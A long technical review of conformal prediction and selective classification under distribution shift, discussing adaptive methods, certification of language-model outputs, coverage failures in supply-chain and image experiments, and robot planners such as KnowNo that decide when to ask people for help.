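The method Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès present in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) works without a description of the shift. It sets the cutoff using a working miss rate in place of α, and updates that rate after each prediction, once the correct label is known. If the set missed the label, the working rate goes down by γ(1 − α), and otherwise it goes up by γα, where γ is a step size chosen by the developer.

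With α at 10% and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 points and a hit raises it by 0.1, so the rate is steady when the sets miss 10% of the time. If the rate falls below zero, the method returns every label, which can't miss, and the rate rises again. It therefore never falls more than 0.9 points below zero. Over a series of requests, the rate falls by one point for each miss beyond a tenth of the requests. If it starts at 10%, it can fall by at most 10.9 points, which allows at most 10.9 such misses. After 1,000 requests, the robot can have missed at most 110 times.

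The argument doesn't depend on where the requests come from, so it covers changes of meaning and shifts that the robot causes, which is much more than reweighting covers. The main drawback is that the method can adapt slowly. Suppose the working rate has to fall from 10% to 3% for the sets to miss only 10% of the requests in a new home. With γ at 0.01, that takes seven more misses than the target allows. With γ at 0.1 it takes less than one, but a single miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 1%, so the robot asks about almost everything until the rate recovers. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes this trade-off and lists several later methods that address it.

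A long-run average also allows bad stretches. A long series of easy requests might raise the working rate to 50%, and the sets could then miss 56 times in a row before the method returned every label. The 2021 paper includes a bound for shorter periods, but it holds only if the size of the shift is known and nobody retrains the model. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), removes those conditions.

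The average is also over all requests, including those where the robot asks, so the error rate when it acts can be much higher.

The need for later labels is a particular problem for a robot, because it gets the label when it asks a question, but when it acts, it learns the label only if somebody says something. Suppose the robot counts silence as approval, every miss is a one-label set with the wrong label, and people report half of the misses. The method holds the reported miss rate at 10%, so the true miss rate is 20%.

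### A small labelled sample from the new setting

A developer who can get a few hundred labelled cases from the new setting can recalibrate with them. Set coverage there is then 90% even with the old classifier, but the misses may be concentrated in the unfamiliar cases. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) propose a way to reduce this concentration in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*.

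Their method uses part of the new sample to train a simpler second model, called the audit model, to predict whether the old classifier's top label is correct. Suppose the old classifier picks the plastic bowl with 95% confidence, and the audit model gives that pick a 60% chance of being right. If there are only two bowls, the method replaces the old scores with 60% for plastic and 40% for metal. It then calibrates in the usual way on the rest of the new sample, so set coverage is at least 90% in the new setting, whatever the kind of shift.

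Zhou and colleagues tested this on images of tissue, with a classifier trained at one hospital and a new setting where 10% of the images came from a second hospital. Every method they compared reached 90% coverage overall because they all calibrated on new labels. The ordinary method fell below 90% on the images where the old classifier was least reliable. The audit model improved coverage on those images and kept the sets small, whereas retraining the classifier gave needlessly large sets.

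A second version of the method calibrates separately on the cases that the audit model rates as reliable and those it rates as unreliable, aiming for 90% coverage in each group. The guarantee weakens if the audit model sorts cases wrongly. For example, if 10% of all cases are truly unreliable and the audit model misclassifies 2% of all cases, the theorem guarantees only 68% coverage of the truly unreliable ones. Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation is dependence on the audit model, especially with little data.

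The experiments used at least 200 new labels. A manufacturer could collect that many from restaurants, but could hardly ask every owner for 200. The 90% guarantee would then be an average over restaurants, and it would not protect the one household with a broken dishwasher.

### A running check on what the system releases

Most of these methods limit misses among all requests. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) limits errors as a share of the outputs that one system releases, and its limit holds at every moment. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that guarantees of such different kinds don't generally imply each other, so a developer can't get the limit on released errors by combining the others.

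Khosravi and Huo give the example of a hospital whose language model answers clinical questions. The hospital updates the model every week on its own cases, so the distribution of answers keeps changing. Under its contract, at most 5% of the released answers may fail a check by a verifier, a program that tests them against rules about dosage and the like.

The method considers 15 confidence thresholds and keeps a running total for each, starting at 1. Whenever an answer passes a threshold, the method bets that the answer is right. A right answer multiplies that threshold's total by 1 + λα, and a wrong one multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − α), where λ is the size of the bet and α is the error cap. If the true error rate at a threshold is α or higher, its total does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 600 is at most 1 in 600. A total of 600 is therefore good evidence that the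 threshold is safe, and the system may start using it. With a 5% overall chance of failure, the published algorithm allows each of the 15 thresholds a 1 in 600 chance. The system uses the loosest threshold whose total has reached 600.

The method works while the model changes because each bet is placed before the verifier's result is known and only has to be fair given everything that happened before it. But a low cap requires many answers. With the published formula for the bet, a threshold that makes no errors needs just over 100 answers to pass with a 20% cap and about 2,300 with a 5% cap. Developers can gather some of this evidence in advance with calibration data.

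The guarantee allows the error rate among released answers to exceed the cap by a margin that shrinks as the system releases more of them. It also requires a threshold to stay safe once it has passed. If the model might get worse, the developer can restart all the totals at fixed intervals, but the system needs roughly 100 to 400 rounds after each restart before it works again.

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on 740 streams of questions, including 100 in which the model was updated during the stream. The error rate never exceeded the cap, and in the tests with updates the system released at least half of its answers. In 16 other conditions, they reordered the questions to be as difficult as possible for the method, and in 9 of those the system released nothing. Khosravi and Huo claim in their summary that the method both respected the cap and released answers in every condition, which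 is not true of those nine. Releasing nothing was probably better than exceeding the cap, though. Adaptive conformal inference always released answers in these conditions but exceeded the cap in 15 of the 16, although it was not designed to meet that kind of cap.

The algorithm needs the verifier in every round, including rounds where the system releases nothing, because those rounds provide the evidence for looser thresholds. A program can check dosage rules with very little computation. With a household robot, only the person who made the request can verify what they meant. When the robot rejects a request and asks a question, the answer supplies the label, but whenever it acts, somebody has to look at the bowl and say whether it was the right one. A variant of the method checks a random sample of rounds. Checking one in ten can make certification take ten times as long, which might be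 acceptable for a cap of 20% but not for 5%. Khosravi and Huo assume that the verifier gives a definite verdict, and the cap applies only to that verdict.

### New inputs and the agreement rule

The version-space rule doesn't need these repairs when only the input distribution changes, because the proof that it makes no errors doesn't depend on that distribution. If the rule's assumptions still hold, new inputs make the system ask more often but can't cause errors.

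Suppose a robot that throws away old leftovers has learned from examples that the cutoff is between 4.9 and 5.1 days, and 2% of containers normally fall in that gap. If the household starts leaving everything for about five days, the robot has to ask about nearly every container, but it never throws away the wrong one. A threshold on confidence scores doesn't give this protection, because a classifier may be confident about inputs unlike any in its training data.

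The rule can end up asking about everything, as with vacuuming times when the person never wants vacuuming. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by allowing a few errors. The training examples come from one source, but the test inputs can be anything, including inputs picked by an opponent who knows how the classifier works. The algorithm sees all the unlabeled test inputs before it answers any of them. It guarantees a low error rate on the test inputs and few rejections of inputs from the training source.

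The guarantee holds for any class of limited VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 1 for leftovers cutoffs and 2 for vacuuming intervals. Before this result, there was no such guarantee even for intervals. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), a thesis that includes this work, argues that an algorithm facing arbitrary test inputs needs both the option to reject inputs and the advance look at them.

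For example, suppose a vacuuming robot has 10,000 examples from random times of day, all labeled "no". The person may still want vacuuming during a short interval that all the examples missed. If the robot answers "no" to every new request, an opponent who knows that interval can put every request inside it and make every answer wrong. If the robot must choose its rule before it sees any requests, it can prevent this only by declining to answer for every new time.

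If the robot sees the requests first, it can look for an interval that contains more than 5% of them but no examples, and reject the requests in that interval. It repeats this until no such interval is left. Each step removes more than 5% of the requests, so there are fewer than 20 steps. With 10,000 examples, an interval that contains none of them very probably covers less than 0.15% of the day, so the robot rejects less than 3% of ordinary times. Wherever the true interval is, at most 5% of the requests remain in it, so answering "no" to all remaining requests is wrong for at most 5% of the original requests. These errors can be a much larger share of the requests that the robot answers.

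Surbhi Goel and colleagues point out that a robot that has to respond at once can't wait for a full list of requests. Their paper, *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, studies inputs that arrive one at a time. Some come from a fixed source, and an opponent can insert others at any time. The learner sees the correct label after each input. It tries to minimize the number of wrong answers plus the number of ordinary inputs it rejects. Rejecting an inserted input doesn't add to this total.

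In the leftovers example, a learner that can't reject can be wrong every time, because the opponent can keep presenting a container from the middle of the gap, and whatever the learner answers, some cutoff in the gap makes it wrong. Suppose instead that the learner can reject and knows how the ages of ordinary containers are distributed. While the gap contains a noticeable share of ordinary containers, the learner gives whichever answer would, if wrong, leave the smaller share in the gap, so each mistake at least halves that share. After 14 mistakes, the share is below 1 in 10,000, and the learner then rejects anything in the gap. Over 10,000 containers, it makes at most 14 mistakes and rejects about one ordinary container, however many the opponent inserts.

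Goel and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, the total grows at most in proportion to d² log T, where d is the VC dimension and T is the number of inputs. For vacuuming times, that is much better than a zero-error robot that has to ask every time. If the learner doesn't know the distribution, they have a bound only for simple classes, such as those of VC dimension 1, and it is proportional to √(T log T). Ignoring constants, the two bounds are about 9 and 300 when T is 10,000 and d is 1.

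All of these results require every label to agree with a single hypothesis in the class, and a change of meaning breaks that requirement. Suppose the household gets food poisoning and its cutoff drops from 5 days to 3. The robot's examples still place the cutoff between 4.9 and 5.1 days, so it keeps a 4-day-old container without asking. It asks about a container that is exactly 5 days old, and the person tells it to throw that one away, which is consistent with a cutoff of 4.95. The robot will never discover the change by asking, because it asks only about containers between those two ages. It will find out only if somebody notices a container that it kept and complains.

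A developer could add hypotheses in which the cutoff moves at some date. But a hypothesis in which the cutoff moved five minutes ago fits every example so far, whatever the new cutoff is. The robot would then have to ask about every container unless the developer assumes a limit on how often, or how far, people change their minds.

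## Measurements on classifiers and language models after a shift

The bounds on lost coverage are worst cases. Measuring what a real classifier loses requires calibrating it on one source of cases and testing it on another. In the experiments so far, the loss has ranged from nothing to almost all of the promised coverage.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, an early experiment of this kind, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on a mixture of similar questions and questions from five other collections. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. With a threshold on its confidence scores, it could answer 48% of the mixture at 80% accuracy. They then trained a second model to predict when the first one was wrong, and using its predictions to reject questions raised the share to 56% at the same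 accuracy. Including some unfamiliar questions in the second model's training helped, even if they came from a different collection than the test questions.

### Rejection and gaps between groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) studied five image and language datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Raising the threshold to reject more inputs lowered the average error rate but often widened the gap between groups, and for some groups the error rate on answered inputs went up.

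Suppose a robot receives 100 instructions. In 90 of them the person wants the nearest bowl, and in the other 10 a farther one. If the classifier answers every instruction, it gets 9 of the 90 wrong and 5 of the 10. With a higher threshold, it answers 60 of the 90, with 1 wrong, and 4 of the 10, with 3 wrong. Selective risk falls from 14% to about 6% overall, but it rises from 50% to 75% for the people who want the farther bowl, because the classifier has learned "nearest" and gives its mistakes on their instructions higher scores than its correct answers.

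A shift can then raise selective risk a lot. If half of all instructions came from people who want the farther bowl, selective risk at the same threshold would be about 29%. Jones and colleagues found that rejection helped every group when they first trained the classifier to be about equally accurate on each, but a developer can only train this way for groups that somebody has identified.

The benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues measured how often each label gets rejected in seven two-label datasets where the rarer label made up at most a quarter of the cases. When the methods were set to accept 70% of inputs, the rarer label's share of the accepted cases fell below half of its share in the data for 11 of the 18 methods. Only two methods, both designed for imbalanced data, kept the shares about equal.

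Rejecting a group more often might protect it from errors, so this result doesn't confirm the one by Jones and colleagues. But rejection can also do harm. Pugnana and colleagues warn that if a bank's classifier mostly rejects bad loan applicants, the staff who handle the rejected cases may start to treat rejection as a sign of a bad applicant.

### Images of random noise

The same benchmark also tested inputs entirely outside the training range. On ordinary test data, 8 to 14 methods were statistically tied for the lowest error rate, depending on the acceptance rate and the kind of task. The method that always ranked first trains ten networks and averages their confidence, but its lead was usually too small to be conclusive.

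Some methods exceeded their target error rates even on ordinary data. Pugnana and colleagues combined 16 methods with Geifman and El-Yaniv's tested threshold and set the target at one-tenth of the error rate from always guessing the most common label. The best methods averaged about a third of the target, and the worst almost three times it. Poor confidence scores probably explain the worst results.

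The shifted test images consisted entirely of random pixels. These images have no correct label, so a good selective classifier should reject all of them. None of the 16 methods tested did so on all 20 image datasets. Most methods rejected nearly all of the noise at the lower acceptance rates with classifiers for photographs of house numbers, but most accepted nearly all of it with classifiers for microscope images of tissue.

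The method that rejected noise best also used ten networks, but it measured how spread out their combined predictions were. It accepted 22% of the noise images on average, with 46% accepted when it was set to accept 99% of ordinary images and 15% when it was set to accept 70%. On ordinary images, its error rate was significantly higher than the leaders' in at least one comparison. A method that learns to estimate its own errors was among the worst on ordinary images, but it was one of two that rejected all the noise in the tissue test. A developer who picks a method by its results on familiar data may therefore pick one that is poor at rejecting noise.

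Random pixels are an extreme case, and a separate check for strange inputs could probably catch them. The same check might miss a restaurant kitchen, which looks much more like a home kitchen than noise does.

### Eight supply-chain tasks during COVID-19

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied a real shift that affected eight classification tasks at the same time. The data are supply-chain records, and the tasks include predicting an order's payment terms and the sales office that handles it. Lee trained the classifiers on records from before February 2020, then used the first half of the records from February to July 2020 for calibration and the second half for a first coverage test. The main test used records from after July 2020. The target coverage was 90%.

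The classifiers were gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it. Lee trained 50 for each task on the same data with different random seeds. The table gives average set coverage before and after July 2020. The last column gives the share of the classifier's total feature importance held by its most important input.

| Task | Possible labels | Coverage, to July 2020 | Coverage, after July 2020 | Share of top input |
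|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 54% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 51% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 47% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 49% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 24% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 29% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 24% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 43% |

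Lee calls the last five tasks "robust" because they lost less than 20 points. Only one of those five was still at 90% or above. For shipping point, the sets missed the correct label 27% of the time, almost three times the permitted rate.

Coverage for Sales group was below 90% even before the main test. Lee attributes this to the large number of labels, but the conformal guarantee holds for any number of labels. A likelier explanation is that the shift had already begun, since the calibration cases came from the first part of the February–July period and the first test cases from the later part.

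Coverage also varied among the 50 classifiers, which the averages don't show. For shipping point, the median classifier still had 89.9% coverage, but a minority that failed badly pulled the average down. For sales group, the median was 0.5%. If a company trains only one classifier, the random seed can determine whether its prediction sets still work.

In the three tasks where coverage collapsed, the classifiers became more confident after the shift, so a developer who watched only confidence scores would have thought that things were improving. Higher confidence makes prediction sets smaller, and Lee reports that the sets shrank while coverage collapsed. A system that acts when its set contains one label and asks otherwise would therefore have asked fewer questions as its sets became less reliable.

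Lee traces the failures to classifiers that depend too much on one input. For the shipping condition and sales group classifiers, that input was the sales document number, which is different for almost every order. The training and test records shared only about 2% of these numbers. The sales office classifiers relied on a code for the sales organisation, and about 61% of those codes appeared in both periods.

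### A warning sign before deployment

Lee proposes that developers check the top input's share of feature importance before they deploy a classifier, and treat a share above 40% as a warning. The calculation uses SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs according to how much each contributed, and needs no data from after the shift. Five of the eight tasks were above 40%. Three of those collapsed, the shipping point task lost 18.5 points on average, and the sales office task lost almost nothing.

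Three standard tests for distribution shift were much less useful. They detected a shift in all eight tasks, including sales office, and the strength of the signal was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage.

The evidence for the 40% rule is thin. Lee chose the figure because of a gap between high and low shares in these same eight tasks, and describes it as exploratory. The paper also applies the rule to eight other datasets, two of which lost more than 15 points of coverage. The rule flagged one, a forest-cover dataset that lost 82 points when the test data came from a different area. It missed the other, a set of network-intrusion records, where the top input's share was only 21% and the loss ranged from 0 to 74 points over ten training runs. Four of the remaining six had no real shift, so their good coverage is little evidence for the rule.

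A share below 40% also doesn't mean that the guarantee will hold. The three supply-chain tasks below that threshold all ended with coverage between 81% and 87%. The top input's share is also a better warning sign for the type of classifier that Lee studied than for others. The rank correlation between that share and the loss of coverage, which would be 1 if the two put the tasks in the same order, was 0.83 for the main classifiers but 0.43 for neural networks, which a robot would probably use.

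Lee also tried repairs on the three tasks where coverage had collapsed. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the cutoff after each miss, restored 48 to 72 points of coverage, but its sets for sales group then contained 74% to 89% of the 459 labels. Lee considers the result usable only for shipping condition, where the sets contained about 30% of the 45 labels, or roughly 14. Retraining the classifier every quarter raised coverage by about 19 points for shipping condition, but only from 0.0% to 2.2% for sales group.

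### Calibrating on the classifier's own guesses

Adaptive conformal inference needs the correct label after every prediction. Pseudo-calibration instead uses new inputs without labels and treats the classifier's top choice for each as correct. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs in 10 and 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They shifted the images by changing their appearance and adding random noise, and aimed for 80% coverage.

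The paper's own version, source-tuned pseudo-calibration, keeps the classifier's top label when the classifier is confident and otherwise substitutes a random one. Random labels usually fit badly, so they raise the cutoff and enlarge the sets. Each cell below gives set coverage, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

| Images | Old calibration set | Pseudo-calibration | Source-tuned version | True labels for new images |
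|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, light noise | 72% (0.7) | 78% (0.8) | 90% (1.0) | 80% (0.8) |
| Digits, heavy noise | 24% (0.4) | 33% (0.8) | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |
| 10 categories, light noise | 76% (0.9) | 70% (0.8) | 90% (1.5) | 80% (1.0) |
| 10 categories, heavy noise | 30% (0.8) | 29% (0.8) | 78% (4.8) | 80% (5.1) |
| 100 categories, light noise | 75% (4.5) | 42% (0.8) | 93% (15.2) | 80% (5.8) |
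| 100 categories, heavy noise | 56% (5.0) | 26% (0.8) | 86% (24.6) | 80% (17.1) |

Plain pseudo-calibration did worse than the old calibration set on all the photographs. The top choice always has the best score of any label, so a cutoff based on top choices allows at most one label in each set, and coverage can't be higher than the classifier's accuracy. About 80% of the sets contain a label, however heavy the noise is.

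A system that acts on one-label sets would act on 80 of every 100 heavily altered digits and get 33 of them right, an error rate of 58%. On the heavily altered photographs in 100 categories, about two-thirds of its actions would be wrong. Since it would act just as often as before the shift, nobody could tell from the number of questions it asked that anything had changed.

The source-tuned version did much better, but its coverage was often well above the target. On the lightly altered photographs in 100 categories, its sets had 15.2 labels on average, compared with 5.8 when the experimenters calibrated with true labels. Siahkali and colleagues note that the two methods' sets are nearly the same size at equal coverage, so the extra labels come from exceeding the target. On the heavily altered digits, the source-tuned version still covered only 53%. Another method kept coverage above 96%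 on the digits, but only by returning more than eight of the ten digits on average.

Adding noise to a handwritten digit does not change which digit it is, and the experiments also kept each label equally common before and after the shift. They therefore did not test a case like the home where "clear the table" has come to mean something else. In that home, the classifier would still confidently choose the old meaning, and pseudo-calibration would treat that choice as correct.

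### Language models on harder questions

In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) use conformal thresholds to decide how many answers a language model should generate for each question during training. They also measure how coverage changes when the questions get harder. Their 7-billion-parameter model answers each question several times, and the prediction set contains answers chosen by how often they came up. They calibrate the sets on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with a target coverage of 88%.

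Coverage was 87.9% on other school problems, 83.6% on harder algebra problems, 76.8% on a broader set of harder mathematics problems and 70.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the miss rate rose from 12% on the school problems to 30% on GPQA.

The last figure is difficult to reconcile with the rest of the paper. An answer that the model never gives can't be in the set, unless the cutoff is so loose that the set includes every answer. Fayyazi and colleagues set the permitted miss rate at the share of questions that the model fails in 32 attempts, plus 5 points. For GPQA they set it at 48%, which implies that the starting model found the right answer to about 57% of the questions. Training on school mathematics would have had to raise that share to at least 70%. The same rule implies that the starting model solved 93% of the school problems, but elsewhere they put the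 figure at about 40%. Coverage plausibly falls as questions get harder, but these numbers are weak evidence of how fast.

Fayyazi and colleagues emphasise that coverage always stayed above a theoretical lower limit. That limit depends on the total variation distance between the two sets of questions, which they estimated from solve rates, response lengths and shared vocabulary. These measures only roughly approximate the distance in the theorem, so staying above the limit is less reassuring than it appears.

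### Certifying the answers that a model releases

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, measured errors among the answers the system releases, which is closer to what a user cares about than set coverage. Conformal risk control picks a confidence threshold that keeps the average loss among released outputs under a target. For questions and classification tasks, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. When the model extracts names or fields from a text, the loss can be a fraction, depending on how many items it missed or made up.

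The study covers six language models and eight datasets, and reports 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets from 5% to 20%. Depending on the statistical test, the method certified 51 to 80 of the combinations (at most 11%). On new data from the same source, all the certified combinations met their targets. Across five random splits of the data, at most 1 in 261 certified combinations failed.

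The method certified so few because the models were wrong too often. On one set of factual questions, they got about 80% wrong. If at most 10% of released answers could be wrong, a system answering 100 questions could release the 20 right answers and about 2 wrong ones. It would have to reject the other 78 even if its confidence scores ranked the answers perfectly. The minimum share of rejections is (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the average loss and α is the target. Kotte recommends calculating this before calibrating, which seems like good advice, since it needs only a labelled sample.

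Kotte then tested three kinds of shift. The first split two datasets in their original order to simulate the passage of time. A fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 cases, while adaptive conformal inference missed in one. The second included harder examples up to three times as often. The fixed threshold's failure rate rose from 8% to 56%, while the adaptive method's stayed below 12%.

In the third test, the threshold came from one dataset and the questions or texts from another. The fixed threshold missed a 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. The adaptive method also missed it in 14, at each of seven step sizes. It met the target only by rejecting between 75% and 100% of outputs.

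The move between datasets may not be the main cause of these failures. The average loss was between 40% and 84% on the new datasets, but it was already about 36% and 44% on the two calibration datasets, so a 10% target was hard to meet even without a shift. The first two tests are better evidence about the effects of shift, although oversampling hard examples is an artificial way to produce a shift.

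A monitor that checks every output, including those the system doesn't release, met the target in all 16 transfers. It is closely related to Khosravi and Huo's method. Kotte reports that the monitor can release 65% to 97% of outputs, but those figures come from easier tasks and looser targets. On the 16 transfers, the formula above requires it to reject at least a third of outputs, and more than 80% on the hardest transfers.

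### A test on 2019 records

Lee also repeated the supply-chain experiment on older data, training on 2018 records, calibrating on the first half of 2019 and testing on the second half. No task lost more than 2 points of coverage. This result would have given a developer at the end of 2019 good reason to trust the 90% figure, but after July 2020, three of the eight tasks had lost more than 70 points.

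New sales document numbers alone can't explain the collapse in 2020, because the numbers must have been almost entirely new in late 2019 as well, and coverage held then. Something else about the pandemic must have mattered, or perhaps the classifiers trained on the longer period relied on the numbers more.

Experiments like these can only measure how often a guarantee breaks under shifts that someone has tested. Suppose a manufacturer tries its robot in 20 new homes and coverage stays above 90% in all of them. If the next home is exchangeable with those 20, the chance that the first 20 pass and the next one fails is at most 1 in 21. But the shift broke the guarantee's original assumption that instructions were exchangeable, and this bound makes the same assumption about homes. The second half of 2020 was not exchangeable with 2019, and nobody could have established this in advance from the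 2019 records.

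## Trials with robots that follow instructions

In the supply-chain tests, a company could look up the right label for each order afterwards. When a robot has to work out what a person wants, the label is harder to check, and the robot also has to act on it. Ren and colleagues built a system for this in 2023, called KnowNo. Many later researchers copy its rule or compare their own systems with it.

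### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

KnowNo turns an instruction into a multiple-choice question. A program gives a language model the instruction, a text description of the scene and a few worked examples from other scenes. The model writes four candidate next steps, which should differ in meaning, and the program labels them A to D. Option E is always "an option not listed here". The program then asks the model which option is correct and reads off the probability of each letter as the model's next word. Those five probabilities, scaled to add up to 1, are the confidence scores.

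Scoring each step by the probability of a single letter, rather than of the whole sentence, avoids penalizing long sentences, which are less probable than short ones even when they mean the same thing.

The developers label 400 scenarios with the correct option. This takes about an hour and a half if each task involves one decision, and about four hours if it involves several. The conformal method turns the 400 scores into a cutoff. To keep the chance that an unlucky calibration set leaves coverage below the target to 1%, Ren and colleagues calibrate for higher coverage than the target. With 400 cases and a target of 85%, the developer has to calibrate for about 89%.

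On a new instruction, the robot acts if only one option passes the cutoff. Otherwise the program turns the remaining options into an ordinary question, such as which of two bowls to use. The person picks the right option, describes the missing step if that option is E, or stops the robot if the right option isn't in the set.

### From set coverage to finished tasks

If the person always answers correctly, the guarantee that the set contains the right option also applies to completing the task. The robot carries out the right option if it is the only one in the set, and if there are others, it asks the person, who picks the right one. The robot can therefore fail only if the set misses the right option, which happens at most 15% of the time with an 85% target.

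Under this argument, every answered question counts as a success, so a planner with poor scores can reach the target by asking for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced their usual language model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased towards the letters D and E. With an 85% target, the plans were still right 87% of the time, but the planner asked for help in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%.

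In a task with several steps, what the robot sees at each step depends on what it did before, so the steps are not exchangeable. KnowNo therefore treats the whole task as a single case. During calibration, the developers carry out the right step each time and record the model's confidence in it. The task's score is the lowest of these confidences, so a task with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 scores 0.3.

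Suppose the cutoff from 400 such tasks is 0.2. A task's lowest score is at least 0.2 exactly when every step's score is, so the robot can apply the cutoff one step at a time without knowing what comes later. With a 75% target, at least 75% of tasks have the right step in every set.

The calibration tasks contain only right steps, so a robot that has made a mistake may see scenes unlike any of them. By then the task already counts as a failure, because a prediction set has missed the right step. Until the first miss, every step is right, whether the robot chose it alone or the person picked it, so the scenes match the calibration tasks.

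The developer could instead guarantee each step separately. To promise 85% for a task with three steps, the developer would need 95% at each one, since the three 5% miss rates could add up to 15%. Scoring the whole task avoids this extra strictness if the misses tend to fall in the same tasks. However, the single cutoff has to be loose enough for the hardest step, and the robot uses it for the easy ones too.

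Some instructions have more than one right answer. If someone asks for a soda, either a Coke or a Sprite may do. Ren and colleagues calibrate on whichever acceptable option has the highest confidence, so the prediction set contains at least one acceptable option at the chosen rate. In tasks with several steps, their proof holds only if the person chooses the acceptable option that the model ranked highest, because the calibration tasks followed that path. They therefore list the options in order of confidence and ask people to choose the first acceptable one. If the model ranks Coke higher, a person who prefers Sprite might break this condition without knowing it.

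### Success with help and without it

In one trial, a robot arm sorted three toy foods for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked donuts and candy. The language model's prompt included only some of these preferences. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen followed instructions about drinks, drawers, bins and the microwave. In the table, "plan" means the robot chose the right steps, and "task" means it also carried them out.

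| Trial | Target | Plan right | Task done | Robot asked | Plan right if it never asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, 50 trials | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials, 58% of steps | 41% |
| Office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials | 62% |

KnowNo met its target success rate for plans in both trials, and asking for help was clearly useful. But in the toy food trial, the robot worked without help only 4 times out of 50. At least 34 of the 38 correct plans included an answer from the person, and all four unaided plans could have been among the 12 wrong ones. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about how reliable the robot was alone.

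Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options, from the most probable down, until their confidences add up to a chosen total. When they tuned the simpler method to get the same share of plans right as KnowNo, it asked for help in all of the toy food trials and at 72% of the steps. KnowNo therefore asked fewer questions, though the person still had to stay nearby.

In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in 76%, below the 85% target. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out any step it chooses and that the text description of the scene is correct, which Ren and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work.

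The test scenarios also came from the same generator as the calibration scenarios, so these trials show that the method works when its assumptions hold. They give little evidence of how it would perform in a kitchen the developers didn't anticipate.

The generator also makes up the person's wishes. In the version of the kitchen scenarios in *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024), "Put the Coke in the drawer" is equally likely to mean the top drawer or the bottom one, so no planner can do better than 50% on it without asking. A real household has habits that a good planner could learn, such as always keeping drinks in the bottom drawer, and its members may also have moods that no calibration set records.

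### Errors when the robot is certain

Liang and colleagues retested KnowNo with the version of GPT-3.5 that Ren and colleagues had used and with the newer GPT-4 Turbo. They measured its over-ask rate, which is the share of unambiguous instructions on which the planner is uncertain, and its over-step rate, which is the share of its certain answers that are wrong. For a planner that acts when its prediction set has one label, the over-step rate is the selective risk. Conformal coverage guarantees only that this risk is at most the miss rate divided by the share of sets with one label.

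Their main test had 200 household instructions, many involving hazards such as a plastic tray in a hot oven. Nobody answered questions in this test, and an instruction counted as a success if the set contained what the person wanted. With GPT-4 Turbo and an 85% target, KnowNo's success rate was 84.5%, in line with the guarantee. But its over-ask rate was 51.3% and its over-step rate 35.3%. It would have acted alone on 45 instructions and been wrong on about 16 of them.

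With 15.5% of sets missing the right option and 22.5% holding one label, up to 69% of the one-label sets could have been wrong. The actual rate was 35.3%, about half this limit, because the other 15 or so misses fell among the 155 larger sets, which missed the right option only about 10% of the time. The robot was therefore much less reliable when it acted alone than the 84.5% coverage suggests. In the ImageNet photograph experiment, the largest coverage gap was among larger sets, but here the one-label sets did worse.

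The review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo's use of set size as a statistical rule for when to ask for help, unlike an uncalibrated confidence threshold. But the statistical guarantee covers success with help available, and doesn't usefully limit the errors the robot makes when it decides not to ask.

Liang and colleagues' own method, introspective planning, is meant to improve the language model's judgment before calibration. The developers give the model 400 tasks with their valid options, and it writes an explanation of why those options are valid. For each new instruction, a program finds the three most similar tasks and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then reasons about the instruction, and the conformal step uses its letter probabilities as before.

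The table shows both conformal methods, each with an 85% target, on the hazard test and on 200 kitchen instructions like those in the original KnowNo trials. The limit in the fourth column is the miss rate divided by the share of instructions on which the planner did not ask, assuming no sets were empty.

| Planner, model and instructions | Success | Acted alone | Limit on error | Over-step rate |
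|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5, kitchen | 83.0% | 25.5% | 67% | 58.8% |
| Introspective, GPT-3.5, kitchen | 85.0% | 40.5% | 37% | 36.6% |
| KnowNo, GPT-4 Turbo, kitchen | 83.0% | 28.0% | 61% | 37.5% |
| Introspective, GPT-4 Turbo, kitchen | 83.0% | 39.5% | 43% | 25.3% |
| KnowNo, GPT-4 Turbo, hazards | 84.5% | 22.5% | 69% | 35.3% |
| Introspective, GPT-4 Turbo, hazards | 87.5% | 37.0% | 34% | 21.6% |

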